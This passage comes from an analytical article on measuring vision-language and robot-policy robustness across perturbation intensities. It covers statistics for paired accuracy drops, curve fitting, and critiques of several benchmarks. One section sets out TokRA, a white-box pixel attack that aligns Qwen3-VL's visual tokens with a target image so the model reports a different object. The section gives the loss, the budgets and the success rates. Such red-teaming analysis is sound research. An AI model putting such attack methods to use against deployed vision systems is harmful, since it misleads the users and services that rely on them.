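The average smallest change, which equals the area under the curve, is 5.4 steps for both models. A single summary number, like a single budget, therefore does not show that the curves cross.

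Scionis and colleagues rank models by such an area, divided by the area for an imaginary model whose d(x) on each item is the largest found for any model compared. Using the area avoids choosing one budget, but adding a model to the pool can change every model's score. The area also extends to the budget at which the imaginary model fails on every item, a range that may include changes large enough to alter the right answer. Scionis and colleagues advise looking at where on the curve robustness matters for the intended use.

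Any search can miss smaller harmful changes, so a measured curve lies on or above the true one, and more searching can only lower it, making the model look worse. Scionis and colleagues therefore save effort by first attacking a new model with about 4,000 queries (passes through the model) and rejecting it if its curve already lies entirely below that of an established model attacked with 12,000. However, the established model's curve is also only an upper limit, so an attack that exploits a weakness specific to that model could still reverse the order.

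### Designing a graded test

Testing the effect of intensity requires several levels, which researchers should choose before seeing the main results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to report the level with the largest drop. In one summary, *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* shows each kind of change at the level with the largest average response, but it labels these values as upper bounds.

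The range of intensities tested should start where the change barely matters and end near the point where the right answer stops being recoverable. That end point differs between datasets. Risse and colleagues found two differently labelled traffic-sign pictures that differed by at most 0.07 of the brightness range at any pixel, or about 18 steps out of 255. For handwritten digits, the smallest such difference was 0.88. A pilot on separate items can help locate the range.

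Toxicologists face the same problem when they choose doses. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* proposes checking whether a study contains enough information about the dose-response curve by looking for at least three groups whose responses differ significantly from one another. Five levels of fog that all lower the score by about 10 points would fail such a check and be little better than a single level.

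Every level should use the same items, and the perturbation should differ only in strength. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of spatial and physical reasoning in VLMs, is a good example. It uses noise at three strengths, and for each image the program scales the same random pattern up or down, so a different pattern can't explain a change in a model's score between strengths. The files were fixed before the experiment began, and a readability check on all 136 conditions confirmed that the evidence stayed visible under the strongest noise.

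Using one fixed pattern per image isolates the effect of strength, but the curve may partly reflect where that pattern's darkest grains fall. Repeating the test with a few more patterns would show how much this matters.

The clean condition should also be repeated, because a model's answers can vary without any perturbation. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model's output becomes its next input, and the dose is the number of inserted tokens. The researchers ran two undisturbed controls for each case and recorded how often the two ended differently. If the controls differed in 30% of cases, a 50% rate at some dose would be only 20 points above the background.

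Testing at several levels also helps separate a real effect from such background variation. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* notes that a real response grows with the strength of the perturbation, while the model's random variation does not. A drop of 3 points at one level may be due to chance, but drops of 1, 3, 6 and 10 points at four increasing levels are much harder to explain that way.

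### How certain is a ten-point drop?

Suppose a model answers 400 questions on clear images and again in fog. It is right both times on 240 and wrong both times on 80, while 60 answers turn wrong and 20 turn right. Accuracy has fallen from 75% to 65%. If b of n answers turn wrong and c turn right, then

drop = (b − c) / n,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

The drop is 40/400 = 10 points, with a standard error of √(80 − 4) / 400 = 2.2 points and a 95% interval from about 5.7 to 14.3. Treating the two accuracies as coming from different questions would give a standard error of 3.2 points, and reaching the same precision would then take more than twice as many questions.

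*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired calculation for comparing two models, and it works equally well for comparing two conditions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller when researchers reduce noise, for instance by averaging repeated answers to the same question.

Studies should report b and c as well as the drop. If 40 answers had turned wrong and none had turned right, the drop would still be 10 points, but half as many answers would have changed and the standard error would be 1.5 points.

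The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If the 400 questions come from 100 clips with four questions each, one badly fogged clip can make all four of its answers wrong. If the changes within a clip have a correlation of 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The standard error rises to 3.4 points, and the interval widens to between 3 and 17 points.

The difference between two models' drops is less certain than either drop alone. In the opening example, models A and B lose 10 and 12 points at level 2. If each drop has a standard error of 2.2 and the errors are unrelated, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 3.1. The 25-point difference at level 3 would stand out even if its standard error were twice as large.

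Mild levels need the most items, because their effects are the smallest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop d when a share q of the answers changes, a test needs roughly

n = 7.8 × (q − d²) / d²

items. For a 10-point drop with 20% of answers changing, that is about 150. For a 2-point drop with 10% changing, it is about 1,950. A test with 400 items would therefore probably find no significant effect of level 1 fog on model A, and it would be wrong to conclude that A's accuracy only starts to fall after level 1.

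Testing more levels also raises the chance of a false alarm. Four models, twelve kinds of change and five levels make 240 comparisons with the clean condition. If nothing had any effect, about 12 would still appear significant at the usual 5% level. Testing each curve once for a trend reduces the number of tests to 48, but doesn't show which individual levels do harm. *Closed MCP‐Mod for Pairwise Comparisons of Several Doses With a Control* uses a method that tests for both a dose–response trend and the effect of each dose while limiting the overall risk of a false alarm. It applies this method to a trial of a pain drug in which 400 patients received a placebo or one of three doses. The trial's designers fixed five candidate curve shapes in advance so that nobody could choose one afterwards to suit the results.

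### Fitting a curve and reading off a threshold

A fitted curve combines the measurements from all levels. A common choice is

A(s) = g + (a − g) / (1 + (s / s₅₀)ᵏ),

where a is the clean accuracy, g the accuracy from guessing, k the steepness, and s₅₀ the intensity at which the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach from the study of human vision. The researchers asked models whether they could see a pattern, fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each contrast, and took the contrast at 50% as the threshold. Such a threshold means little for a model that often answers "yes" to a blank picture, so a test of this kind needs blank pictures too.

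The formula has four unknowns, so it can pass through almost any four plausible measurements, leaving no data to test the fit. *MSstatsResponse*, a study of how drugs bind to proteins, shows this problem in simulated data with three doses and a control. One program that fits a four-parameter curve missed every protein with a strong response, while a method that assumed only that the response doesn't reverse direction as the dose increases still found most of them.

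That weaker assumption is easy to apply. If the drops at four levels are 5, 9, 7 and 20 points, the middle two are out of order, and the fit replaces both with their average, 8. This is reasonable if the reversal is probably noise, but it would also erase a real improvement at the third level. A study should therefore plot the raw points alongside the fitted line.

The fog level at which a model fails depends on how much loss counts as failure. If we treat the three fog levels as evenly spaced and join the measured points with straight lines, model A loses 5 points at level 1.4 and model B does at level 0.6. A therefore seems to tolerate more fog if the limit is 5 points. If the limit is 20 points, B seems more tolerant, because A reaches it at level 2.3 and B never does within the tested range. The limit has to be based on what the model will be used for.

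An interval for a threshold can be estimated by randomly drawing a new set of clips from the test set, of the same size and with repeats allowed, then refitting the curve. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting thresholds form the interval. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* permits a study to claim a threshold only if this whole interval lies within the range of doses tested. By that standard, the entry for model B's 20-point threshold should be "above level 3", not a number extrapolated from the curve.

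## What studies find when they vary the intensity

Graded tests have found real pairs of models that behave like the hypothetical Models A and B. These tests have also found perturbations that do more harm when mild than when strong, and attacks whose relative success depends on the budget.

### Which corruption looks the worst

The earlier comparison between darkened and glass-blurred pictures comes from *VLM-RobustBench*, which covers 11 open models. It applies 42 kinds of change at three strengths each and seven that are either on or off, for 133 settings in total. The main results are averages over nine of the models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMBench's questions are mostly about what a picture shows, and MMMU-Pro consists of ten-option exam questions from many subjects.

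The table gives the average loss on MMBench for three Qwen3-VL models, in percentage points.

| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Solarising (inverting the brightest tones) | 5.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Upsampling (enlarging the picture) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

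Which perturbation looks most harmful depends on the intensity tested. Tests of only the mild versions would suggest that glass blur is the main danger and elastic warping is harmless, but in the strong versions, warping reduces performance about six times as much as glass blur. Only JPEG compression would be judged the same way at every level.

Glass blur does less harm as it gets stronger, perhaps because of how it works. The usual program randomly swaps pixels with their neighbours and blurs the picture. The published settings for the three levels differ only in the width of the blur. If the amount of swapping stays the same, a wider blur smooths over the ragged edges that the swapping leaves, so the "strong" version may contain less of the distortion that affects the model.

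Enlarging a picture sixfold doesn't remove any detail, so the damage in the upsampling test must come from a later step. *VLM-RobustBench* attributes it to interpolation artefacts. But if the program cropped the enlarged picture back to its original size, only a thirty-sixth of the scene would remain, and many questions would be unanswerable. Measuring human accuracy at each level would settle this.

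Some of the on/off changes clearly don't preserve meaning for every question. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points on average and mirroring the picture lowered them by 6.9, but the answer key stayed the same, so some recorded errors may have been correct answers for the altered picture.

### An attack at five budgets

*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026), from a different group than *CAVALRY-V*, tests an attack called TokRA. The attack changes the pixels of a source picture until the model's visual tokens resemble those of a target picture, position by position. To make a model see a cat instead of a dog, for example, an attacker has to make the cat appear and the dog disappear, and the paper measures both.

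The main model, Qwen3-VL, passes visual information to its language model in four streams. One enters at the input and three, called DeepStack, join at early layers. Let fₛᵢ(x) be the token at position i in stream s. TokRA minimises

L = −average over s and i of cos(fₛᵢ(x + δ), fₛᵢ(x_target)),

with the usual limit of ε on each pixel value. As each token moves towards the target, it also moves away from the source, so one loss serves both aims. The comparison attack works on the output text instead. It raises the probability that the model answers a question about the main object with the target's name.

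A perturbation succeeds only if the model names the target as the main object, confirms that the target is present and denies that the source is present, in three separate conversations. A language model judges the replies. The table shows the results for 469 pairs of pictures, on Qwen3-VL and its predecessor.

| Budget, out of 255 | Qwen3-VL confirms target | Qwen3-VL, full replacement | Qwen2.5-VL confirms target | Qwen2.5-VL, full replacement |
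|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

At 1/255, TokRA replaced almost nothing in still pictures, but at 16/255 it reached 72% on Qwen3-VL. The output-text attack stayed at about 24% from 4/255 to 16/255. TokRA's lead was about 14 points at 4/255 and 48 points at 16/255, so the gap measured at a single budget depends on which budget is used.

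The output-text attack may level off because of how it was set up. It stops as soon as the model would produce the target's name, and each step moves a pixel value by 0.5/255. An attack that stops within eight steps can't have moved any value by more than 4/255, so it produces the same image at all three of the larger budgets. Its loss also contains nothing about the source, so even with a larger budget the attack isn't optimized to remove the dog. The plateau therefore doesn't show that the model resists larger changes.

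The model confirms the target but still fails one of the other two questions for 26% of pictures at 2/255, 42% at 4/255 and 34% at 8/255. The share rises and then falls because many pictures pass through partial replacement on the way to full replacement. A test at one budget can't show whether a partly altered picture is near the beginning or the end of that process.

However, the model can confirm the target even when an attack hasn't succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also adapted an older encoder attack, PA-Attack, which never achieved a full replacement on pictures, but the model still confirmed the target in 8.1% of cases at 1/255 and 10.7% at 16/255. Some of the scenes may contain both objects, and some pairs of categories are close in meaning. The 35.0% at 2/255 is therefore better compared with a baseline of about 8% than with zero.

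TokRA's own curve also understates the worst case. Aligning only the three DeepStack streams raised full replacement at 4/255 from 38.2% to 50.1%, while aligning only the main stream gave 12.6%. These results support the paper's argument that models appeared robust at 4/255 and below because the attacks were weak. They also mean that a better attack could raise the new figures again.

On 128 pairs of five-second video clips, TokRA fully replaced the source in 35.9% of cases at 1/255, a single brightness step, and in 63.3% at 2/255. Varying the number of frames sampled per clip from four to twenty changed the result by less than 8 percentage points, so having more visual tokens to attack doesn't seem to explain the success rate. The clips and the pictures come from different datasets, and the video question accepts an activity as well as an object, so the comparison doesn't establish that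 video is inherently easier to attack.

All these results assume white-box access and an input that reaches the model without compression or resizing. For video, the noise covers only the frames the model will sample, so the attacker must also know the sampling rate. On a third model, LLaVA-1.5, the attack didn't converge within 500 steps, and the researchers report no success rate for it. They also didn't compare the judge with human raters. The low budgets were enough under ideal conditions, but an attack on a real service would probably need a larger one.

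### Errors that corruption corrects

*VLM-RobustBench* separately counted the answers that corruption changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The table gives both counts as shares of all questions, averaged over models and the 42 graded changes.

| Benchmark and movement | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, right to wrong | 1.8% | 3.4% | 6.3% |
| MMBench, wrong to right | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
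| MMMU-Pro, right to wrong | 2.2% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| MMMU-Pro, wrong to right | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |

Stronger corruption turns more right answers wrong and more wrong answers right. Before corruption, the nine models answered about 88% of the MMBench questions correctly. Strong corruption turned about 7% of those right answers wrong and about 15% of the wrong answers right. Accuracy still fell because the models had started with many more right answers than wrong ones.

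At the mild level on MMMU-Pro, nearly 4% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Someone who looked only at accuracy at that level would conclude that almost nothing had happened.

*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* examines such changes across 13 models, 19 corruptions and five intensity levels. It finds that mild corruption can raise a model's accuracy, and it investigates whether the gains are reliable. Following each question through all five levels helps to show this. If a wrong answer becomes right at level 2 and wrong again at level 3, the gain is temporary, but a test at level 2 alone would count it as a success.

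These gains may not be as large on ordinary questions. The study kept 849 of its initial 4,000 questions, largely because three small models changed their answers to them as the corruption grew. If a model answered A, A, A, B and B at the five levels on a question with four options, the question would score (4/3) × (1 − 0.6² − 0.4²) = 0.64 for instability. A question that got the same wrong answer at every level would score zero. Questions chosen this way are good for studying reversals, but they produce more reversals than a typical test would.

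According to the study, the models' probabilities can also become less reliable while accuracy improves. This is partly due to how the study measures reliability. One component of the measure is the gap between a model's confidence in its chosen answer and a target, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer with 40% confidence, and after corruption gives the right answer with 35% confidence, the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.65, so this component treats the correction as a deterioration. Penalising hesitant answers this way is defensible, but it means that low-confidence corrections score badly by definition.

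### A higher start and a steeper fall

In visual chain-of-thought, a model predicts a box around the relevant region of a picture, crops it, and answers from both the crop and the whole picture. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, tested two models with and without this step on four datasets, using 12 perturbations (eight corruptions and four white-box attacks) at five levels each.

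With the extra step, the models lost 26.3% of their clean accuracy on average, compared with 18.6% without it. They were still more accurate with the step than without it in 79 of the 96 combinations of model, dataset and perturbation. On the dataset TextCaps, for example, LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.6% on clean pictures with the step and 52.0% without it. Gaussian noise nearly eliminated this difference, with scores of 50.5% and 50.0%. Under defocus blur, the model scored lower with the step (31.4%) than without it (36.0%).

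Testing only on clean pictures would therefore overstate the extra step's benefit in poor conditions, while testing only at one high intensity could miss most of its benefit in good conditions. A buyer needs to know how quickly the benefit shrinks as pictures get worse and how often the pictures will be poor.

Xu and colleagues attribute the steeper fall to the cut-outs, because a perturbed image can lead the model to misplace the box. This is plausible and would be simple to test by giving the model the correct box at every intensity. If the two curves then fell at the same rate, misplaced boxes would be the cause.

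The paper's accuracy curves, which come from the bird dataset CUB, are less precise than they look. Every reported accuracy on CUB is an even whole percentage, as it would be with 50 questions. With that many questions, the standard error at 58% accuracy would be about 7 points. Without the extra step, LLaVA-1.5 appeared to improve from 58% to 64% under Gaussian noise, which would be a difference of only three questions. For three of the attacks on this dataset, the paper's two main tables disagree on whether accuracy rose or fell. The attack levels also vary settings such as the number of steps and the step size, so those curves partly measure the attacker's effort.

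### Medical images fading to black

Most graded tests stop while some of the picture is still visible. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) instead added noise or blur to medical images in 15 levels, from the clean image at level 0 to a completely black one at level 14. At every level, the model had the option to decline to answer.

They followed only images that the model had answered correctly and with high confidence when clean. With two possible answers, this means a probability of at least about 91% for the right one. Of the three models they screened, only MedGemma had enough such cases, between 33% and 59% of each dataset. Because of this selection, the curves start at 100%, can't show whether the model corrects initial errors, and don't describe how it handles its full workload.

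The researchers define a breaking point as the first level at which the share of confident, correct answers falls to what a model would get by always naming the most common class in the sample. With four equally common classes, that share is 25%. At the breaking point, the model still committed to an answer 16% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset and the kind of degradation.

A high rate of answering at the breaking point isn't necessarily a fault, as Hao and Floresca acknowledge. The breaking point describes the whole sample, so a particular image may still be readable there, and answering is then correct. Determining how many of those answers lacked support would require asking doctors at which level each image becomes unreadable.

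The black image at level 14 is a useful check because a correct answer there can't come from the picture. Within each of the skin and retina datasets, every item has the same question. MedGemma's answers were deterministic, so at level 14 it must have given the same answer to every item in a dataset. If that answer is melanoma, all the melanoma cases are scored as correct. A case that was right at level 3, wrong at level 8 and right again at level 14 may then look like a recovery when the model has only given its default answer. The researchers therefore also report the patterns without the black image.

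In the third dataset, VQA-RAD, the questions vary, so the wording can give away the answer. Without providing the picture, the researchers compared the probability of the right answer given the real question with its probability given an empty one. Items with more informative wording were more likely to be among the confident, correct cases and to get an answer at the breaking point. The association was modest, with scores of 0.65 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

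Testing at only one intermediate brightness level would mix together answers read from the image, answers guessed from the question and default answers that happen to be right. Tracking the answer in each case as the image darkens to black helps to separate them.

### Robots at three severities

The closest real match for models A and B comes from a robot benchmark, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which applied 22 perturbations at three levels to seven VLAs. The perturbations affect the camera images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper, its movements or the scene. Each VLA ran 40 simulated tasks with five random seeds, which gives 200 runs per VLA at each level of each perturbation. The total, including clean runs, is 93,800.

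| Change and policy | Clean | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, π0.5 | 97.0% | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| Motion blur, TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 64.5% |
| Missing body readings, π0.5 | 97.0% | 69.5% | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Missing body readings, TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 68.0% | 39.5% | 0.5% |
| Distracting clauses, OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Extra objects, π0.5 | 97.0% | 75.5% | 82.0% | 93.0% |

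π0.5 and TBD-VLA perform practically equally under mild motion blur, but under strong blur π0.5 almost never succeeds, while TBD-VLA performs as before. When body readings are missing, the two policies are again equal at the mild level, but TBD-VLA's performance drops sharply at the strong level. A test at the mild level would have missed both weaknesses. For distracting clauses, the mild level is enough, because a single added clause already makes OpenVLA-OFT fail.

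The mild and medium levels for missing body readings differ in two ways, though. At the mild level, the program drops a tenth of the readings and fills each gap with the previous value. At the medium level, it drops half of them and fills the gaps with zeros. TBD-VLA's fall from 68.0% to 39.5% could come from either change. To separate them, a test would have to vary the share of missing readings while filling the gaps the same way each time.

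The graded results also reveal a problem that testing at a single level would have hidden. For π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and TBD-VLA, even the mildest version of every perturbation leaves the success rate at least 17 points below the clean rate. JPEG compression at quality 90 is barely visible, yet it lowers π0.5's success rate from 97.0% to 74.5%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.6 brightness steps lowers it to 74.0%, and noise five times as strong lowers it only to 70.0%. At the mildest level, 18 of the 22 perturbations leave π0.5's success rate between 68.5% and 76%.

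So many unrelated disturbances are unlikely to do nearly the same damage. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* found that a degraded picture or a reworded instruction hardly affected the same policy, though on different tasks. More likely, the perturbed runs differ from the clean ones in some other way. Running the perturbation software at zero strength would test this, since the result should match the clean rate if nothing else differs.

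Until someone does that, the differences between levels are more trustworthy than the losses from the clean condition. Chen and colleagues report that π0.5 lost 34 points on average over all perturbations and levels. Its smallest loss at any mild level was 21 points. If the set-up caused 21 of the 34 points, the perturbations would account for about 13.

### Why some curves are out of order

Performance falls most consistently when each increase in intensity removes more of what the task needs. All seven robot policies did worse with every increase in the delay between a command and the movement. Each increase in how much of the camera image was covered also lowered success for the four policies just named. On MMBench, the models' scores fell steadily as upsampling and elastic warping grew stronger.

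Other curves go up and down. *VLM-RobustBench* counts a violation when a milder version of a change does more harm than the next stronger one. By that rule, 30.2% of the curves on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro contain a violation. If strength made no difference, the losses at the three levels would come in random order, and five of the six possible orders (83%) would be violations. Strength therefore matters on both benchmarks, but much less clearly on MMMU-Pro. In the robot study, 31 of the 88 curves across the four policies (35%) rise at least once.

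Sampling noise explains many of these reversals. *VLM-RobustBench* argues that it can't, because fixed random seeds make every result repeatable. But repeating a test on the same questions doesn't show what would happen with different ones. The MMMU-Pro sample also seems to be smaller than the 532 questions the paper reports, because the scores fit a sample of 324. No number of correct answers out of 532 rounds to the clean score of 31.5%, for example, but 102 out of 324 does.

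With 324 questions and the answer changes in the table above, a single loss measured at the mild level has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The average loss rises from 0.4 to 0.9 to 1.7 points, so each step between levels is smaller than that error. On MMBench, the average loss rises from 0.7 to 1.9 to 4.6 points, and the standard error at the mild level is only about 0.6 points.

Chance also accounts for most of the robot reversals. At 70% success, 200 runs give a standard error of 3.2 points, and nearly all the rises in success from one level to the next are below 7 points. The larger rises all come from adding objects to the scene. π0.5's improvement from 75.5% to 93.0% is about five times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest that a disturbance can sometimes help by changing the robot's path. Alternatively, the program may not always have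 found free space for five objects and may have run some scenes without them, which would bring success back towards the clean rate. Counting the objects in the recorded scenes would test this.

Noise matters more when a model can use language priors to infer answers from the question without the picture. Removing the picture lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where the drop for Qwen3-VL-4B was 7.1 points. When accuracy depends this little on the picture, perturbing the picture has little effect, and small random changes can easily reverse the order of the intensity levels. Testing only questions that the model can't answer without the picture would reduce the problem.

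That model even scored higher than its clean result in 99 of the 133 settings (74%). *VLM-RobustBench* takes this as evidence that the model barely uses the pictures, and the small gain from having a picture supports that reading. But all 133 comparisons use the same clean score. If the model happened to miss a few borderline questions on the clean pictures, most of the altered versions would look like improvements. The 99 improvements are therefore much weaker evidence than 99 independent ones would be.

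The paper attributes the damage from glass blur and warping to patch structure. Scrambling the detail inside an encoder's patches may produce features unlike any from training, while darkening the picture doesn't change the layout inside each patch. This fits the broad pattern, but strong shot noise lowered Gemma's MMBench score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' by 5.1, and a property that all the encoders share can't explain such a difference. It also doesn't explain why a stronger glass blur should do less harm, unless the pixel swapping stayed constant. A better test would apply the same glass blur to encoders with different patch sizes and check whether the most harmful blur width changes with patch size.

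## Controlled simulation and real variation in inputs

A response curve gives a model's failure rate at each intensity, but not how often users will encounter that intensity. The curves in the previous sections also show how models respond to changes that an experimenter made. To predict how a model will perform on real roads, for example, one must know whether simulated fog has the same effect as real fog, and how often real fog occurs.

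### What control buys

Suppose a fleet operator compares a model's answers on real foggy clips with its answers on real clear ones. The model fails on 20% of night clips and 5% of daytime clips, and fog makes no difference. If 60% of the foggy clips but only 20% of the clear ones come from night drives, the failure rates are

fog: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%

clear: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%.

Fog appears to add six points even though it has no effect. The operator can correct for this by comparing night clips only with other night clips, but this works only for recorded factors. An experimenter who adds fog to a simulated street changes only the fog.

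In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used controlled simulation to find out why some robot policies hardly react to reworded instructions. In one test they kept the scene the same and changed only the object named in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the runs they inspected, the arm carried out the original task. The policies had seemed robust to rewording because the instructions had little influence on their actions. Recordings of robots at work would rarely contain two identical scenes with different instructions.

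Simulation also makes large tests practical. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with 28 robot tasks and 19 kinds of change, with each combination run 200 times. A full set is 106,400 runs, which would take about 3,500 hours on a real robot at two minutes a run. The simulator runs many scenes in parallel and takes less than half a day.

Simulation has other benefits in the crossing clip. The simulator's records supply the right answers, the same pedestrian can step off the kerb at the same moment in a hundred kinds of weather, and nobody gets hurt if the car fails to brake.

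### What control costs

Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator handles only rigid objects and doesn't capture uncertain friction, force feedback or the way a sliding object sticks and slips. A policy that depends on such effects could behave quite differently on a real table.

The designer also chooses which factors to vary and by how much. *LIBERO-Plus* applies seven kinds of change to tasks in the LIBERO simulator. The table shows the success rates of three of the ten policies tested.

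| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting position | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Light | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise, blur and fog | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

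Fei and colleagues call these perturbations modest, but the camera can swing around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees or move to twice its normal distance. A real camera knocked during cleaning would probably move much less. UniVLA's 4.3% is an average over the range the designers chose, and a narrower range could give a very different number.

The selection of tasks also affects the averages. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 altered tasks, removed those that all or most models solved, balanced the rest and kept 10,030. OpenVLA-OFT completed about 73% of the candidates and 69.6% of the final set. The final set has 1,599 camera tasks and 1,076 background tasks, so camera changes count about 1.5 times as much in the total. These weights depend partly on which tasks the tested models solved, and they don't measure how often cameras move or backgrounds change in practice.

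The benchmark's five difficulty levels have a similar origin. Level 1 contains the tasks that all four reference models completed, level 2 those that three completed, and so on to level 5, which contains those that none completed. Like other scales based on reference models, this one is circular, because the four models' average success must be 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% at the five levels. The paper nevertheless plots these averages as though the levels measured intensity.

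### From failure rates to risk

A benchmark that averages over all its levels treats thick fog as though it were as common as clear weather. To estimate how often a model will fail in use, one has to weight each condition by its frequency. If f(c) is the share of inputs that arrive under condition c, and p(c) is the model's failure rate under that condition, then

expected failure rate = Σ f(c) × p(c),

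where the sum covers all conditions and the shares add up to 1.

In this example, the hypothetical models A and B from the discussion of single-intensity tests both fail on 10% of questions in clear weather. The table adds two places where someone might use them.

| | Clear | Fog level 1 | Fog level 2 | Fog level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's failure rate | 10% | 12% | 20% | 50% |
| Model B's failure rate | 10% | 18% | 22% | 25% |
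| Share of driving in a dry city | 90% | 7% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of driving in a foggy valley | 50% | 20% | 15% | 15% |

In the city, model A's expected failure rate is 9 + 0.84 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 10.6%. In the valley, it is 5 + 2.4 + 3 + 7.5 = 17.9%, with the same response curve. Model B's rates are 10.9% and 15.7%, so A is slightly better in the city and B is better in the valley. Averaging the four columns equally gives 23% for A and 18.8% for B. Both averages are higher than either model's rate in either place, and they would lead the city's buyer to choose B, even though A is slightly better there.

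In the city, about 85% of A's failures happen in clear weather, because most driving does. Making A more robust to thick fog could lower its overall failure rate by at most 0.25 points. But if failures in fog are more dangerous, the buyer should multiply each term in the calculation by the harm a failure does in that weather, and thick fog may then matter most.

The conditions have to include combinations. Suppose 2% of driving time is in fog and 30% is in darkness. The two would coincide 0.6% of the time if they were independent, but almost 2% of the time if nearly all the fog came at night. If the failure rate in dark fog were 60%, the combination would add 0.36 percentage points to the overall failure rate in the first case and nearly 1.2 in the second. The separate frequencies of fog and darkness are the same in both cases, so someone has to count how often they occur together.

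### Between the simulator and the street

Most tests fall somewhere between a fully simulated scene and a recording in which nobody interfered.

| Method | What is real | What the tester controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | nothing in the picture | the whole scene | rendering and physics may be wrong |
| Synthetic overlay on real footage | the original events and camera | type and strength of the effect | the scene doesn't react to the effect |
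| Edited real video | most of the picture | the requested change | the edit may be incomplete or spill over |
| Staged physical trial | objects, light and camera | a few chosen factors | few trials, and no dangerous ones |
| Recorded natural variation | everything | only which recordings to use | factors vary together, and answers need labelling |

The torchlight attack on household objects was a staged physical trial. Video editing can go badly wrong, as it did with the editors that achieved only a seventh of a requested physical change. An overlay avoids that problem because it leaves the recorded events unchanged, but it can be unrealistic in other ways. For example, overlaid rain doesn't make the road slippery or cause the drivers in the clip to slow down.

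*Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026) introduces PVRBench, a benchmark that overlays 12 effects on existing videos. The effects fall into four groups: lighting, camera motion, occlusion and weather. A program adapts each effect to the depth and layout of the scene and keeps it consistent from frame to frame. Every model gets the same altered clips. The original videos show indoor rooms and drone flights over cities, and some of the drone footage comes from simulators.

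The paper reports more than 9,000 videos, but the two source collections contain only 1,547 and 288 clips. One clean and four altered versions of each clip would make 9,175, so the count probably includes all five versions. If so, the results depend on about 1,800 independent scenes, and error bars should be based on that number.

| Model | Accuracy on clean clips | Accuracy on altered clips |
|---|---|---|
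| Gemini-3-Pro | 62% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B with ROVA | 59% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ROVA | 53% | 47% |

Every model in this table did worst under occlusion. Occlusion is also the effect most likely to cover the evidence needed to answer, so some of those errors may be on questions that people couldn't answer either.

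ROVA is a training method from the same paper. A program makes an altered copy of each training video, and the model answers the same question about both. The model receives a reward for a correct answer in the required format, and a further reward if its answer and reasoning on the altered video match those on the clean one. As training proceeds, ROVA also sorts the altered videos by difficulty, dropping the ones the model handles easily, training on the moderately hard ones, and storing the hardest to try again later.

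The altered training videos have shuffled frames as well as the visual effect. A shuffled clip no longer shows whether the light turned red before the pedestrian set off, so rewarding the model for keeping its answer to such questions teaches it to ignore the order of events. The sorting step should set such clips aside as too hard, but it relies on the model's judgement of whether the clip contains enough information.

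ROVA clearly improves scores on PVRBench. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the altered videos and how much from extra training of any kind. The paper compares ROVA with ordinary reinforcement learning, but it reports ROVA's accuracy in that comparison as 53% in the table and 47% in the text.

He and colleagues also tested effects that were absent from training. A larger model trained on weather and occlusion scored 52.9% with camera shake and 53.6% with altered lighting. Training with random blocks hidden instead gave 45.4% and 47.1%. The benefit therefore carries over from one synthetic effect to another. These tests don't show whether it also carries over to a drone in real rain, because PVRBench's perturbations are all synthetic, according to the paper's own comparison of benchmarks.

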